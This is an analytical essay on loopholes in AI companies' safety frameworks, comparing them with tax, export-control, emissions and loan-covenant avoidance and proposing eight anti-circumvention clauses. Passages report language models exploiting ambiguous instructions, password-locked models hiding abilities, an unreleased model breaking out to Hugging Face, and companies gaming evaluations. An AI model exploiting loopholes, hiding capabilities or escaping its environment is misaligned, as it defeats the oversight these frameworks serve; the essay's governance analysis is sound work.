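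The finding about pauses groups rather different changes. Anthropic removed its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework still requires a halt at the Critical level, and the reviewer who criticised it pointed to its competitor clause. Both companies changed their texts openly, so the finding is about weaker promises rather than broken ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index to suggest that the voluntary system had "begun eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place". That is a fair reading of the texts, but the evidence on conduct ends two months before OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

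The index's experts graded the frameworks under the same four headings as the December 2025 scores, which were based on 65 criteria. Their indicators and evidence came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, so the index doesn't independently confirm those scores.

### One clause under two methods

OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, provided three conditions are met. Ratings of the clause show how much a rating depends on the method. Coggins and colleagues, who looked at what the clause lets OpenAI do, noted the conditions but still rated it as encouraging the company to tolerate more dangerous capabilities, because it allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards when it otherwise could not.

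Wang and colleagues did not score this clause, but their method is easy to apply to it. A scorer could turn its conditions into three indicators: whether the company must assess the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than its rival. The clause satisfies all three, so OpenAI would score 100%. Adding a fourth indicator, whether the company will keep its safeguards whatever its rivals do, would lower the score to 75% even though the clause is the same.

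Scoring OpenAI's conduct would be harder still, because the company does not appear to have used the clause. A scorer could give no points because there is no evidence that OpenAI met the conditions, or full marks because it never had to meet them. Wang and colleagues chose full marks for companies that had no images to label.

Both methods describe the clause accurately. The affordance rating is more useful for finding ways out of the commitment, but it would not show which condition to fix. The indicators would show this if the scorer also tested whether each condition could be effective. For example, a requirement to announce a change earns a point even if the announcement gives a rival grounds for lowering its own safeguards.

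### What a score cannot detect

A low score for vague wording is not evidence of evasion, because a company with a vague framework may be careful in practice and has little reason to search for loopholes in a promise that hardly restricts it. A precise framework scores better but gives the company more exact wording to work around, so high scores could go together with more circumvention. None of these studies tested that, since none compared a framework's score with what the company did when it neared a threshold.

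Public documents also reveal little about what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, said only that companies' implementation of their frameworks "can be mixed".

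Circumvention is especially hard to score because it looks like compliance. The hypothetical company that swapped in harder hacking tasks a week before its test would earn one point each for having a threshold, running an evaluation and publishing the result. A scorer could detect the swap only with the old tasks, the date of the change and the model's results on both sets.

Scorers could improve on this and keep their rules consistent by awarding the point as before and recording in a separate column any conduct that works against the purpose of the promise. Wang and colleagues published their reasons and sources for all 480 decisions, so another team could add that column to their results, though it would cover only publicly known conduct.

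Assessors with access to a company's records could see more, but such assessments are rare. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers pay some outside testers, including those working with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to internal use, and it said testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Those auditors would need to see the discarded versions of tests as well as the final results to catch a company that swaps its tests.

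## Field data and experiments on precise rules and general clauses

Researchers can hardly use the frameworks to test whether precise wording encourages circumvention, because few frameworks exist and few models have come near a threshold. Tax, trade, car emissions and lending offer better evidence, because many parties have faced the same rule or outsiders could measure the product.

### Staying just below the line

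In France, several labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found more firms just below that size, and fewer just above it, than the rest of the distribution would predict, a pattern economists call bunching. Economists measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms well away from a threshold and comparing that curve with the actual numbers near the threshold. The estimated cost of the laws was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, so even a moderate burden can keep firms below a threshold.

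A Spanish tax threshold is closer to a safety evaluation, because crossing it brings scrutiny. A special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunched just below that figure, especially in industries whose transactions leave a paper trail, where the unit could find more by looking closely.

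This method needs a large number of firms, and only a few developers train models with around 10²⁶ operations. A single model at 9 × 10²⁵ would not show that its developer was avoiding the threshold, since the developer may have run out of money or chips. But the tax and labour studies suggest that ordinary companies will stay under a clearly defined threshold.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

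In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly.

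| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside the limits until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside the limits; needed a licence from April 2025 |

The Commerce Department changed its metric after a year. It dropped the condition on data exchange and added limits on processing power per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from getting the same result by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score fell just below a new limit of 2,400. The H20 was much weaker for training models, but it had fast memory, which greatly helps in running them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next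 day". The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

Nvidia could fairly reply that a published limit tells a company what it may sell. Still, officials needed a year to close the first gap and longer to close the second, even though they could read the chips' specifications and rewrite the rule without Nvidia's consent. Outsiders can do neither when an AI company designs a model to fit its own framework.

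### Tests that match normal use

American emissions law deals with products that behave well only under test by prohibiting "defeat devices". These are parts or software that make the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. There are a few exceptions, such as when the official test already substantially includes those conditions, or when there is a real need to protect the vehicle from damage. Regulators do not have to prove why the manufacturer installed the device.

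Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that tracked steering, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise the official emissions test. The software fully activated the emissions controls during the test and weakened them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable emissions-measuring equipment. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

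The definition would suit AI evaluations well, because it compares performance under test with performance in use. A company that tests a model without the tools its customers get would fail that comparison. The university's researchers could obtain the cars, and outsiders can likewise get access to a public model, but not to an internal one. The exceptions also need limits. Carmakers in Europe relied so heavily on the engine-protection exception that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that it covers only sudden and exceptional damage, not ordinary wear.

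### Avoidance after a general rule

Many countries have adopted general anti-avoidance rules in different years, so researchers can compare companies that became subject to one with companies that did not. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, made this comparison before and after each country introduced or strengthened its rule, and combined the results. Companies' tax avoidance fell by a statistically and economically significant amount. The fall was largest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, so the rule did not deter only those that were already cautious.

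The effect was also strongest for companies incorporated where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. This matters for AI because outsiders rarely have the records needed to prove that a company circumvented its framework.

Countries seldom introduce a general anti-avoidance rule without changing other laws, however. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China's general rule took effect in 2008. They attributed the fall partly to the accompanying consolidation of Chinese tax law. Courts can also strike down a rule before it has much effect. Poland introduced a general rule in 2003, and its Constitutional Tribunal had struck it down by May 2004, as Cowx and Kerr (2020) noted in an early draft of their study.

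A tax authority could enforce all of these rules, so the studies measure the combined effect of a broad clause and an official who can use it.

### How J.Crew moved its trademarks

Private loan contracts are the closest match to safety frameworks because no regulator enforces the text and a borrower in trouble has a strong incentive to search it for gaps. The important differences are that lenders negotiate the wording with the borrower and can sue.

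Two private equity firms bought the clothing company J.Crew in 2011 and loaded it with $1.6 billion of new debt. Its lenders had a claim on its trademarks if it failed to pay. By 2016, J.Crew badly needed to refinance a separate set of notes, which ranked behind the loan. Its loan agreement allowed it to have "unrestricted subsidiaries", companies that it owned but that the lenders' restrictions and claims did not reach. Ayotte and Scully (2021), in *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress*, describe how it used one:

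1. J.Crew had an outside firm value the trademarks, at $347 million.
2. It combined two exceptions to its limits on investments, one for $150 million and one for $100 million. Together they let it move 72% of the trademarks to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, which was still subject to the loan's restrictions but did not owe the debt.
3. A third exception let a subsidiary of that kind make investments financed with the "proceeds" of an investment it had received. J.Crew treated the trademarks as proceeds and passed them on to a new unrestricted subsidiary.
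4. The bank acting for the lenders agreed to release their claim on the trademarks.

J.Crew then issued new notes backed by the brands and exchanged them for the old ones. The noteholders had ranked behind the lenders, but now ranked ahead of them on the company's best-known assets.

The third exception was probably meant to let J.Crew invest overseas without a US tax charge. Adding the word "cash" before "proceeds" would have blocked the transfer, but the agreement ran to more than 87,000 words, and Ayotte and Scully think its drafters probably never imagined this use. J.Crew gave the lenders three days to accept an offer of partial repayment. If a majority accepted, the rest would receive nothing and lose their right to sue. More than 88% accepted.

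### How fast lenders closed the gap

Lenders responded with clauses called blockers. A J.Crew blocker stops unrestricted subsidiaries from owning important assets, usually only intellectual property. Lenders introduced the Serta blocker after the mattress company Serta Simmons's "uptier" of June 2020. In an uptier, a bare majority of lenders vote to let the borrower create new debt that ranks first, then swap their own loans into it, leaving the minority's loans ranked below. The Serta blocker requires every affected lender to consent before anyone can lower the ranking of their loans.

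*The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) tracks how terms changed across 664 loan contracts from January 2016 to June 2022.

| Protection in new loans | Before the manoeuvre became known | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No unrestricted subsidiaries at all | About half | About half |
| Ban on moving intellectual property to them | None | Most loans that allow such subsidiaries |
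| Any block on an uptier | About 40% | Over 85% |
| Special consent needed to rank behind new debt | About 10% | About 70% |

Drafters can evidently close a gap within two years, but they took much longer to close the one J.Crew used. Although the case was well known, the ban on moving intellectual property became common only in the second half of 2020, after several more companies had copied the manoeuvre at the start of the Covid pandemic.

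Buccola and Nini infer that lenders continued to allow unrestricted subsidiaries because the flexibility is valuable, for example to finance a new line of business separately. Bargaining power may also be part of the reason. In their data, loans to companies backed by private equity were 28.7 percentage points more likely to allow such subsidiaries. *Weak Credit Covenants*, a study of 1,240 credit agreements, found that clauses weakening the restrictions were as common as the restrictions themselves, and that covenants were significantly weaker in buyout loans. Nobody bargains with an AI company over its framework, so a gap that stays open there is even weaker evidence that it benefits anyone besides the company.

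Blockers have kept spreading. In private credit, where funds lend directly, 45% of deals in the third quarter of 2025 had a J.Crew blocker, up from 15% at the start of 2023 (Fortune, 2025). 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) describes the main blockers as nearly standard in new American leveraged loans. But the loopholes remain common when older contracts are included. Miller (2026), in *Lens on Loopholes Q1’26 Update*, found that 31.0% of the loans in a major index still had the J.Crew loophole in March 2026, and 34.2% had the Serta loophole.

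The presence of a clause is also a poor guide to its strength. Octus, a research firm, sorted the J.Crew blockers in European leveraged loans from 2025 into "good", "bad" and "ugly", and rated only about 10% as good. Some blockers apply only when the borrower first names a subsidiary as unrestricted, and not to later transfers. Others cover investments but not sales. CreditSights thought a hard cap on what a borrower can put into unrestricted subsidiaries was more promising, because a single number leaves less to negotiate away.

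Miller's figures on another loophole suggest that many loans let the borrower judge its own compliance. PetSmart used this loophole in 2018 to release its online business, Chewy, from guaranteeing PetSmart's debt by giving up a minority stake in Chewy. Only 20.6% of index loans allow this freely, but 82.5% allow it either freely or under certain conditions. Covenant Review's *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026) reports that the borrower typically decides whether it has met those conditions.

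### The manoeuvres that came next

Each blocker covered the last manoeuvre, and borrowers found others. Cleary Gottlieb's *Defense Against the Dark Arts?* (2025) lists nine types of blocker, most of them named after the company that made each one necessary:

- Incora (2022) issued new debt to friendly lenders, which gave them enough votes to approve the rest of the plan.
- At Home (2023) arranged for new lenders to hold two claims for the same money, so that $100 of lending produced $200 of claims.
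- Pluralsight (2024) moved assets to a subsidiary that was not unrestricted but did not guarantee the loan either, which put it outside an ordinary J.Crew blocker.

In December 2024, a federal appeals court rejected Serta's uptier because a private exchange with chosen lenders was not an "open market purchase". Better Health reportedly first had its favoured lenders extend their loans' due date, which made them a separate class. It then exchanged the loans of the whole class, so it could say that it had treated everyone in the class alike. An AI company that may choose which models to group together for testing could similarly draw the groups in its own favour.

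New loan contracts also started to include wording designed to get around the court's ruling. Covenant Review found such wording in 36% of new broadly sold loans in 2025, up from 23% in 2024. Its *New Language on Integrated Transactions Could Give Borrowers Significant Flexibility in Litigation* (January 2026) describes a clause that lets the borrower decide whether simultaneous steps count as one transaction or several, and their order. The Ramsay approach would not work against a party with that power.

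Covenant Review counted 4 such manoeuvres in 2019, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. *The Year in LMEs*, by Bulaon, Eckhardt and Muroff, used a narrower definition and counted 34 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. These totals do not prove that blockers fail, because many troubled companies borrowed before blockers were common.

In a sample of 58 uptiers, about 41 involved loans with no blocker and 17 involved loans with one. The effect this implies depends on how many comparable loans had blockers. If 40% did, a loan with a blocker was about 62% as likely to suffer an uptier as a loan without one, and if 60% did, it was only 28% as likely. Blockers probably help, though lenders careful enough to insist on one may also choose sounder borrowers.

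Ayotte and Badawi (2023), in *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, offer a reason why new gaps keep appearing. They simulated contracts that evolve by combining terms from earlier contracts that had performed well. Over time, the simulated parties learned to permit more activity safely, but this also created more situations in which a wrong term could matter and increased the damage each flaw did. AI frameworks develop in much the same way, by copying and adjusting, and they cover increasingly capable models.

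A blocker also needs protection against amendment. Cleary Gottlieb points out that if a simple majority of lenders can delete the clause, the borrower only has to recruit that majority first. An AI company that can amend its framework alone can delete the clause without anyone else's agreement.

### The price of a general clause

Some lenders now ask for an "omni-blocker", which prohibits any transaction with a specified result, however the borrower achieves it. It is the lending equivalent of a general anti-avoidance rule. White & Case describes it as a catch-all for innovations the market has not yet seen. In October 2025, Cleary Gottlieb found that such clauses were relatively rare and untested in court, and appeared mostly in contracts written after an earlier manoeuvre or for borrowers in severe distress. 9fin found two in loans to companies backed by private equity in the first half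 of 2026.

Borrowers resist general anti-circumvention clauses because they want to keep their options for refinancing. Octus estimated from past losses that senior lenders should be willing to give up about 0.6 percentage points of interest a year for such a clause, or $3 million a year on a $500 million loan. Some lenders are also lukewarm because they expect to be in the favoured group next time. A general clause can be as weak as a specific one if it defines its central term narrowly or gives the borrower discretion over when it applies.

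Lenders who leave out the general clause can't count on judges to supply it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *LME Litigation in Focus* (2026), claims that a borrower broke an implied duty of good faith generally fail. In a case about the telecoms company Mitel, a New York appeals court reasoned that sophisticated lenders could have prohibited the disputed amendments if they had wanted to. Judges also disagree about whether to assess linked steps separately or together. In December 2025, a Texas judge examined each step of Incora's plan separately and upheld it. Weeks later, a New York judge let a claim against the freight company STG Logistics go ahead, partly because the company's steps might form a single transaction.

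Two of these disputes involved a term that was not limited to cash, with opposite effects. J.Crew benefited because an exception mentioned "proceeds" without that limit. In July 2026, a bankruptcy court ruled against Serta's uptier because a duty to share "payments" also covered a swap of debt. Unqualified terms broaden both duties and exceptions, which is a good reason to draft duties broadly and exceptions narrowly.

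### What people do with loose wording

Experiments can vary the text of a standard while holding everything else constant. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced preparers of company accounts how they would classify a lease. Preparers applying a less precise standard were less likely to make the aggressive choice, which was to keep the lease off the balance sheet, than those applying a more precise one. This is probably because preparers cannot be sure they have satisfied an imprecise standard, so cautious ones leave a margin for error.

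An earlier survey fits this result. In Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), 253 auditors at one large firm described 515 attempts to manage reported earnings. When a standard was precise, managers tended to structure transactions around it, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the result. When it was imprecise, managers relied on favourable judgements instead.

Other experiments found that people also stretch loose wording. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) gave tax professionals either a vague standard for how strong a client's position had to be or a stricter, more exact one. Those with the vague standard interpreted it in the client's favor, while those with the exact standard interpreted the evidence in the client's favor and ended up about as aggressive. An AI company with an exact capability threshold could similarly favor itself when judging whether a test result was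 representative.

People can show this bias in good faith. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) had pairs of people negotiate over the same accident claim. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Similarly, staff who read a framework for the first time with a launch date in mind may sincerely believe that the convenient reading is the correct one.

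The wording of a question can reduce bias in judgments about ambiguity. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about disputed statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly affected their answers when they were asked whether a text was ambiguous, but this bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning. OpenAI could have asked people outside the company whether ordinary readers would agree on the meaning of its cybersecurity rule before it called the rule ambiguous.

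### Who applies the general wording

The tax data and the lease experiment support general wording, while the loan cases and the study of tax professionals cast doubt on it. Much of this conflict depends on who applies the wording. Companies facing a general anti-avoidance rule expect an official to read it against them, and people who prepare accounts expect auditors and regulators to review their choices. The tax professionals, however, were applying the standard themselves, for a client. An AI company interpreting its own purpose clause is in the same position as the tax professionals, so the favourable results apply to it only if someone outside the company also has a role in interpreting the clause.

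The evidence on precise rules is more consistent than the evidence on general clauses. Firms, chip designers and borrowers all moved to the nearest position that the text left open. This finding should transfer fairly well to AI commitments, because the behavior requires only a clear limit and a reason to avoid it. Precise rules can still be useful, since Serta blockers protected many lenders against one particular maneuver.

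AI companies differ most from borrowers in how many cases there are to learn from. Covenant Review (2026) found that in the first quarter of 2026, lenders obtained almost every named blocker in all the loans that followed a manoeuvre. The lenders had mostly lost money first. They learned what to ask for from dozens of such losses, whereas a handful of AI companies will produce few cases, and one of those could be a catastrophe.

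### Language models as loophole finders

Attacking a draft before it takes effect is a cheaper way to find its flaws. *Bounties for Errors* (Rasmussen and Simkovic, 2020) argues for market-testing contracts by paying people to find mistakes in them. Language models could now do some of that work. In 2022, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed that legislators use an AI system called Shelter Check to search draft tax laws for avoidance schemes.

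Models can exploit loose wording. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction from a user whose goal conflicted with it. For example, a model told to hand over "some" of its goods could hand over as few as the word allows. The stronger models exploited such readings, and their written reasoning explicitly identified both the ambiguity and the conflicting goals. The instructions were short and far simpler than a loan agreement or a framework with definitions spread over many pages, but models have improved a great deal since.

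Legal judgement was less reliable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases and found that a model could name a different winner when asked the same question again. This instability is a serious fault in a judge, but it matters much less in a search for loopholes, because a drafter can run the search many times, check each suggestion by hand, and accept many false alarms to find one real loophole.

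A company could first test the searcher by planting a known gap in a copy of its framework. The J.Crew agreement would make a poor test because it is probably in the models' training data. Even a good search covers only the manoeuvres the model generates, so finding no gaps does not show that the text has none. The company could also use the search to find gaps to exploit. Outsiders could run their own search if they had advance notice of a new text.

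### How far elicitation moves a result

Several studies indicate how much weak elicitation can change a test result. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov, Volkov and Volk, 2024) reports a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. The teams used different models, so elicitation explains only part of the gap. But a company with a threshold of 50% could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whose methods it copied.

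Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, converted such gains into equivalent increases in training compute. Most of the techniques they examined, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, improved results on the relevant benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than twenty times would. The 14% of extra fine-tuning in the earlier compute example is small by comparison. These estimates come from older models, and developers now build several of the techniques into models during training, so testers may have less to add.

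In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked if they could score the model's answers. A few demonstrations cost very little compared with a frontier training run, so a company can rarely cite expense as a reason for testing only with prompts.

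## A set of clauses, drafted and tested against the cases

No company has adopted the eight clauses proposed below, but most are based on wording that a legislature, a group of lenders or an AI company already uses. A company could add them to its framework without changing its capability thresholds or safeguards.

1. *Purpose.* This framework exists so that no model able to cause or enable severe harm runs, inside or outside the Company, without safeguards that match its abilities. The Company will state the purpose of every other commitment beside it. A purpose may extend a duty but never reduce one.
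2. *General clause.* If a main effect of any label, step or series of steps is to delay, weaken or remove a safeguard or evaluation, the Company will act as if it had not taken that step. This does not apply if the Company shows that the risk is no higher as a result.
3. *Aggregation.* Models that the Company, its affiliates or its contractors make count as one if they share a pre-training run, if the Company trained one on another's weights or collected outputs, or if the Company sells or uses them together. The Company will add up their training compute. It will treat each as having the highest capability that any of them shows, alone or combined, unless it has tested that model separately and keeps it apart from the rest.
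4. *Evaluation.* Before it tests a model, the Company will record the tests, elicitation methods and pass marks that will decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. It may add tests, but may replace one only with a test at least as likely to reveal the capability. It will test a version at least as capable as any it deploys, and will treat a capability as present until it can rule it out.
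5. *Deployment.* The Company deploys a model, whatever it calls the release, once anyone uses the model for anything except testing, or once the model can act outside a test environment that the Company has checked is sealed. Before then, the Company will finish its evaluations and put in place every safeguard whose purpose applies to that use. It will publish its report by the day it deploys the model to anyone outside the Company.
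6. *Interpretation.* If a commitment has two reasonable readings, the Company will follow the stricter one until it publishes a clarification. A clarification that relaxes a duty does not apply to a model whose pre-training has already begun. The exceptions written in this framework are the only exceptions.
7. *Amendment.* The Company will publish every change to this framework with its reasons, and for the next 30 days will follow whichever text, old or new, is stricter on each point. A change that relaxes a duty does not apply to a model that has reached the relevant threshold or may reach it within six months. If a duty depends on a standard that the Company has not yet published, the duty applies in full until 30 days after publication.
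8. *Competitors.* In any decision under this framework, the Company may use a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own only after 30 days' public notice, and never below a published minimum. It will count all such reductions together when it judges the added risk. Each reduction ends after 90 days unless the Company gives notice again.

### Purpose and the general clause

A framework has no legislative record to show what each promise was for, so the purpose clause requires the company to write that down. The clause covers any model that "runs" because a purpose limited to released models would exclude the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The clause is also much narrower than Anthropic's aim that benefits should exceed costs.

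The rule that a purpose can extend a duty but not narrow it comes from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which OpenAI pointed to the risk behind a safeguard to argue that the safeguard was not yet due. The rule's drawback is that some duties are broader than their purpose requires, and the company would still have to carry them out until it amended the text.

A company could get around the clause by stating narrow purposes for its rules. If it wrote that its security rules exist to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, for example, nobody could use that purpose to extend the rules to employees. Readers could object when the company published the text, but could not make it broaden the purpose.

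The word "main" in the general clause comes from British and European tax law, but here it applies to effects instead of purposes. The clause uses "a main effect" because most manoeuvres also have a commercial benefit. The hypothetical company that shipped a much stronger system as an update could argue that *the* main effect was to keep customers' software working, but it could hardly deny that skipping a six-week evaluation was *a* main effect, so it would have to treat the system as a new model.

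The second sentence of the general clause protects a company that replaces one safeguard with another that works as well. The company has to show that the new safeguard works as well because it has the records, and because general anti-avoidance rules worked best in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

The clause is weakest against omissions. A company that never plans a test for some danger has taken no step that anyone could disregard. The company can also dispute the comparison, for example by arguing that it would never have built the model if it had needed to run the full evaluation.

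### Which models count as one

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain sample that any developer may copy. It calls for risk assessment to continue through every later development of a model from the same pre-training run. The aggregation clause starts from that rule but also covers models trained on another model's weights or outputs, because a distilled model usually has its own training run.

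In the earlier compute example, a developer fine-tuned a model to 1.026 × 10²⁶ operations and used it to train a student model with another 1.026 × 10²⁵. Under the clause, each model counts as having used about 1.13 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. The three specialised hacking models that together completed 73% of simulated attacks would also count as one model, which would exceed a threshold of 50%.

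The company must keep a separately tested model "apart from the rest" because otherwise it could test the three hacking models one at a time, show that each fails alone, and go on selling them as a set. The word "collected" keeps the clause from covering too much. Text from the web contains many answers that older models wrote, and if the clause covered any contact with those answers, everything a company has ever built could count as one model.

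That limit leaves a gap, because a company could publish its teacher model's answers, gather them as ordinary web text, and deny having collected them. It could also learn from a rival's model, which the clause does not cover. In both cases an outsider would have to rely on the capability tests. Customers can also connect two models the company sells separately, and the company could fairly say it had kept them apart.

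### Fixing the tests in advance

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a rule setting aside 1% of compute for elicitation, because a specific method can become outdated.

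These are good reasons not to fix a test for years. The evaluation clause fixes it for only one model, starting just before testing begins, and lets the company add a better test at any time. A company that discovers a new danger halfway through can therefore add a test for it, but cannot drop a test whose threshold its model has just exceeded.

OpenAI already does part of this. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its final decision also reflects a broader judgement of all the evidence. Under the evaluation clause, OpenAI could freely use that judgement to raise a rating, but could use it to lower one only if the evidence ruled out the capability.

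The phrase "at least as likely to reveal the capability" requires a way to compare tests. Suppose the pass mark on an old test is 50%, and two earlier models scored 45% and 55%. On a harder new test, they score 20% and 30%, so an equivalent pass mark is about 25%. A company that kept the mark at 50% would be using a much weaker test, even though the questions were harder.

The requirement about versions responds to reports that OpenAI ran some safety checks on earlier versions of models and not on the ones it released. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* cited these reports. The clause does allow a company to test a stronger version than most customers will get. For Astra, for example, OpenAI published results for the model with the access it gives to approved cyber defenders, which is more permissive than the ordinary product.

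The last rule, that a capability counts as present until the company can rule it out, resembles one that OpenAI now uses for monitoring. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A capability test takes longer than 30 minutes, but the company can still assume the capability is present until testing rules it out.

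A company could still choose weak tests from the start. It could also learn a lot about a model before officially testing it, because engineers see scores throughout training. Recording the tests before training starts would reduce this problem, though tests chosen that early are more likely to be out of date.

### When deployment begins

The deployment clause exempts testing, so that outside testers can examine a model before the company has finished its own assessment. Everything else counts as use, whether by a customer or an employee. METR's sample text has similar triggers, calling for light evaluations before more teams get access to a model, the model gets new tools, or the developer uses it to run significant internal operations.

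A company could meet much of this duty with checks it already has. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. A company that adopted the deployment clause would have to run such a check on every model and could drop it only by amending its framework.

Safeguards against malicious outsiders add little protection when only vetted engineers can access the model. The clause therefore requires each safeguard "whose purpose applies to that use". This works only if the company has written down what each safeguard is for.

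The most likely evasion is to extend testing indefinitely. Engineers could spend months "testing" a coding model by having it write the company's own software. A useful check is whether the company keeps what the model produces. If the code goes into a product, the company is using the model, even if it calls the project a test.

The clause also requires the company to check that a test environment is actually sealed and doesn't just look sealed. If the company skipped this check, it would count as having deployed the model as soon as the model gained a way out.

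### Readings, amendments and missing standards

The interpretation clause routinely applies a doctrine that contract law uses only as a last resort. It dates a model from the start of pre-training because "already trained" is hard to apply to models that companies keep updating. A clarification that relaxes a duty therefore does not apply to any version of a model whose pre-training began before the clarification. A company that builds on the same base model for two years could wait that long to benefit.

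A company could avoid the clause by insisting that its text has only one reasonable meaning. Outsiders could test that claim by asking whether ordinary readers would agree, which is the question used in the survey of law students. The clause's final sentence rules out unwritten exceptions, such as the one xAI claimed for coding models.

Anthropic's current amendment clause lets it publish a change on the day the change takes effect. A waiting period would fix that, but it would also delay improvements. Under the proposed clause, the company follows the stricter of the old and new texts on each point for 30 days, so new safeguards start at once and removed ones stay in force for that period. The words "on each point" prevent a company from removing one protection, adding another, and calling the new text stricter overall.

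Some changes are hard to classify. In version 3.4, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that AI progress no faster than before would not cross it, even if the company estimated that progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. Its reason was that other factors might keep cancelling out the acceleration. A critic could call this a relaxation, while Anthropic could call it a better description of the self-improvement it was always worried about. For the first 30 days the dispute would not matter, because the reading that covered more models would apply.

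The ban on relaxing duties for a model near a threshold relies on forecasts that companies already make. OpenAI, for example, forecasts which models will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But a company with a fast release schedule may always have some model within six months of some threshold, and could then hardly ever relax the duties for its next model. That would be too strict if a threshold turned out to be badly wrong.

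Companies also promise standards and then fail to write them. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that its threshold and safeguards for cyberattacks were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 without having settled them, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic had also committed to defining the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, but it dropped that commitment in version 2.1 because it thought capability thresholds did not come in neat levels. The last sentence of the amendment clause lets a company put off writing a standard, but requires it to pause work on any model that reaches the threshold first. Publishing the missing standard would not count as a relaxation, since otherwise work on a model already at the threshold could never resume.

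### Limiting the competitor clause

The proposed clause would add notice, a minimum, a running total and an expiry date to OpenAI's three conditions for lowering its safeguards.

The running total stops a company from making one small increase in risk after another. A company that considers any increase under 5% too small to matter could make one 4% increase, but a second would bring its total to 8.2%, which is over the limit. The clause would not stop two companies from making one 4% increase each, which together would also add 8.2%.

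The published minimum matters most when a third developer releases a comparable model with almost no safeguards, because nearly any reduction then looks harmless by comparison. Anterola and colleagues favour a common industry minimum because, they argue, when one company adopts weaker triggers, others come under pressure to match it.

The words "in any decision under this framework" stop the company from using the same argument elsewhere, for example in an ordinary review of its safeguards. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play a major part in a decision to go ahead. Adding this requirement would be useful because people other than those who run the product would also have to accept the comparison.

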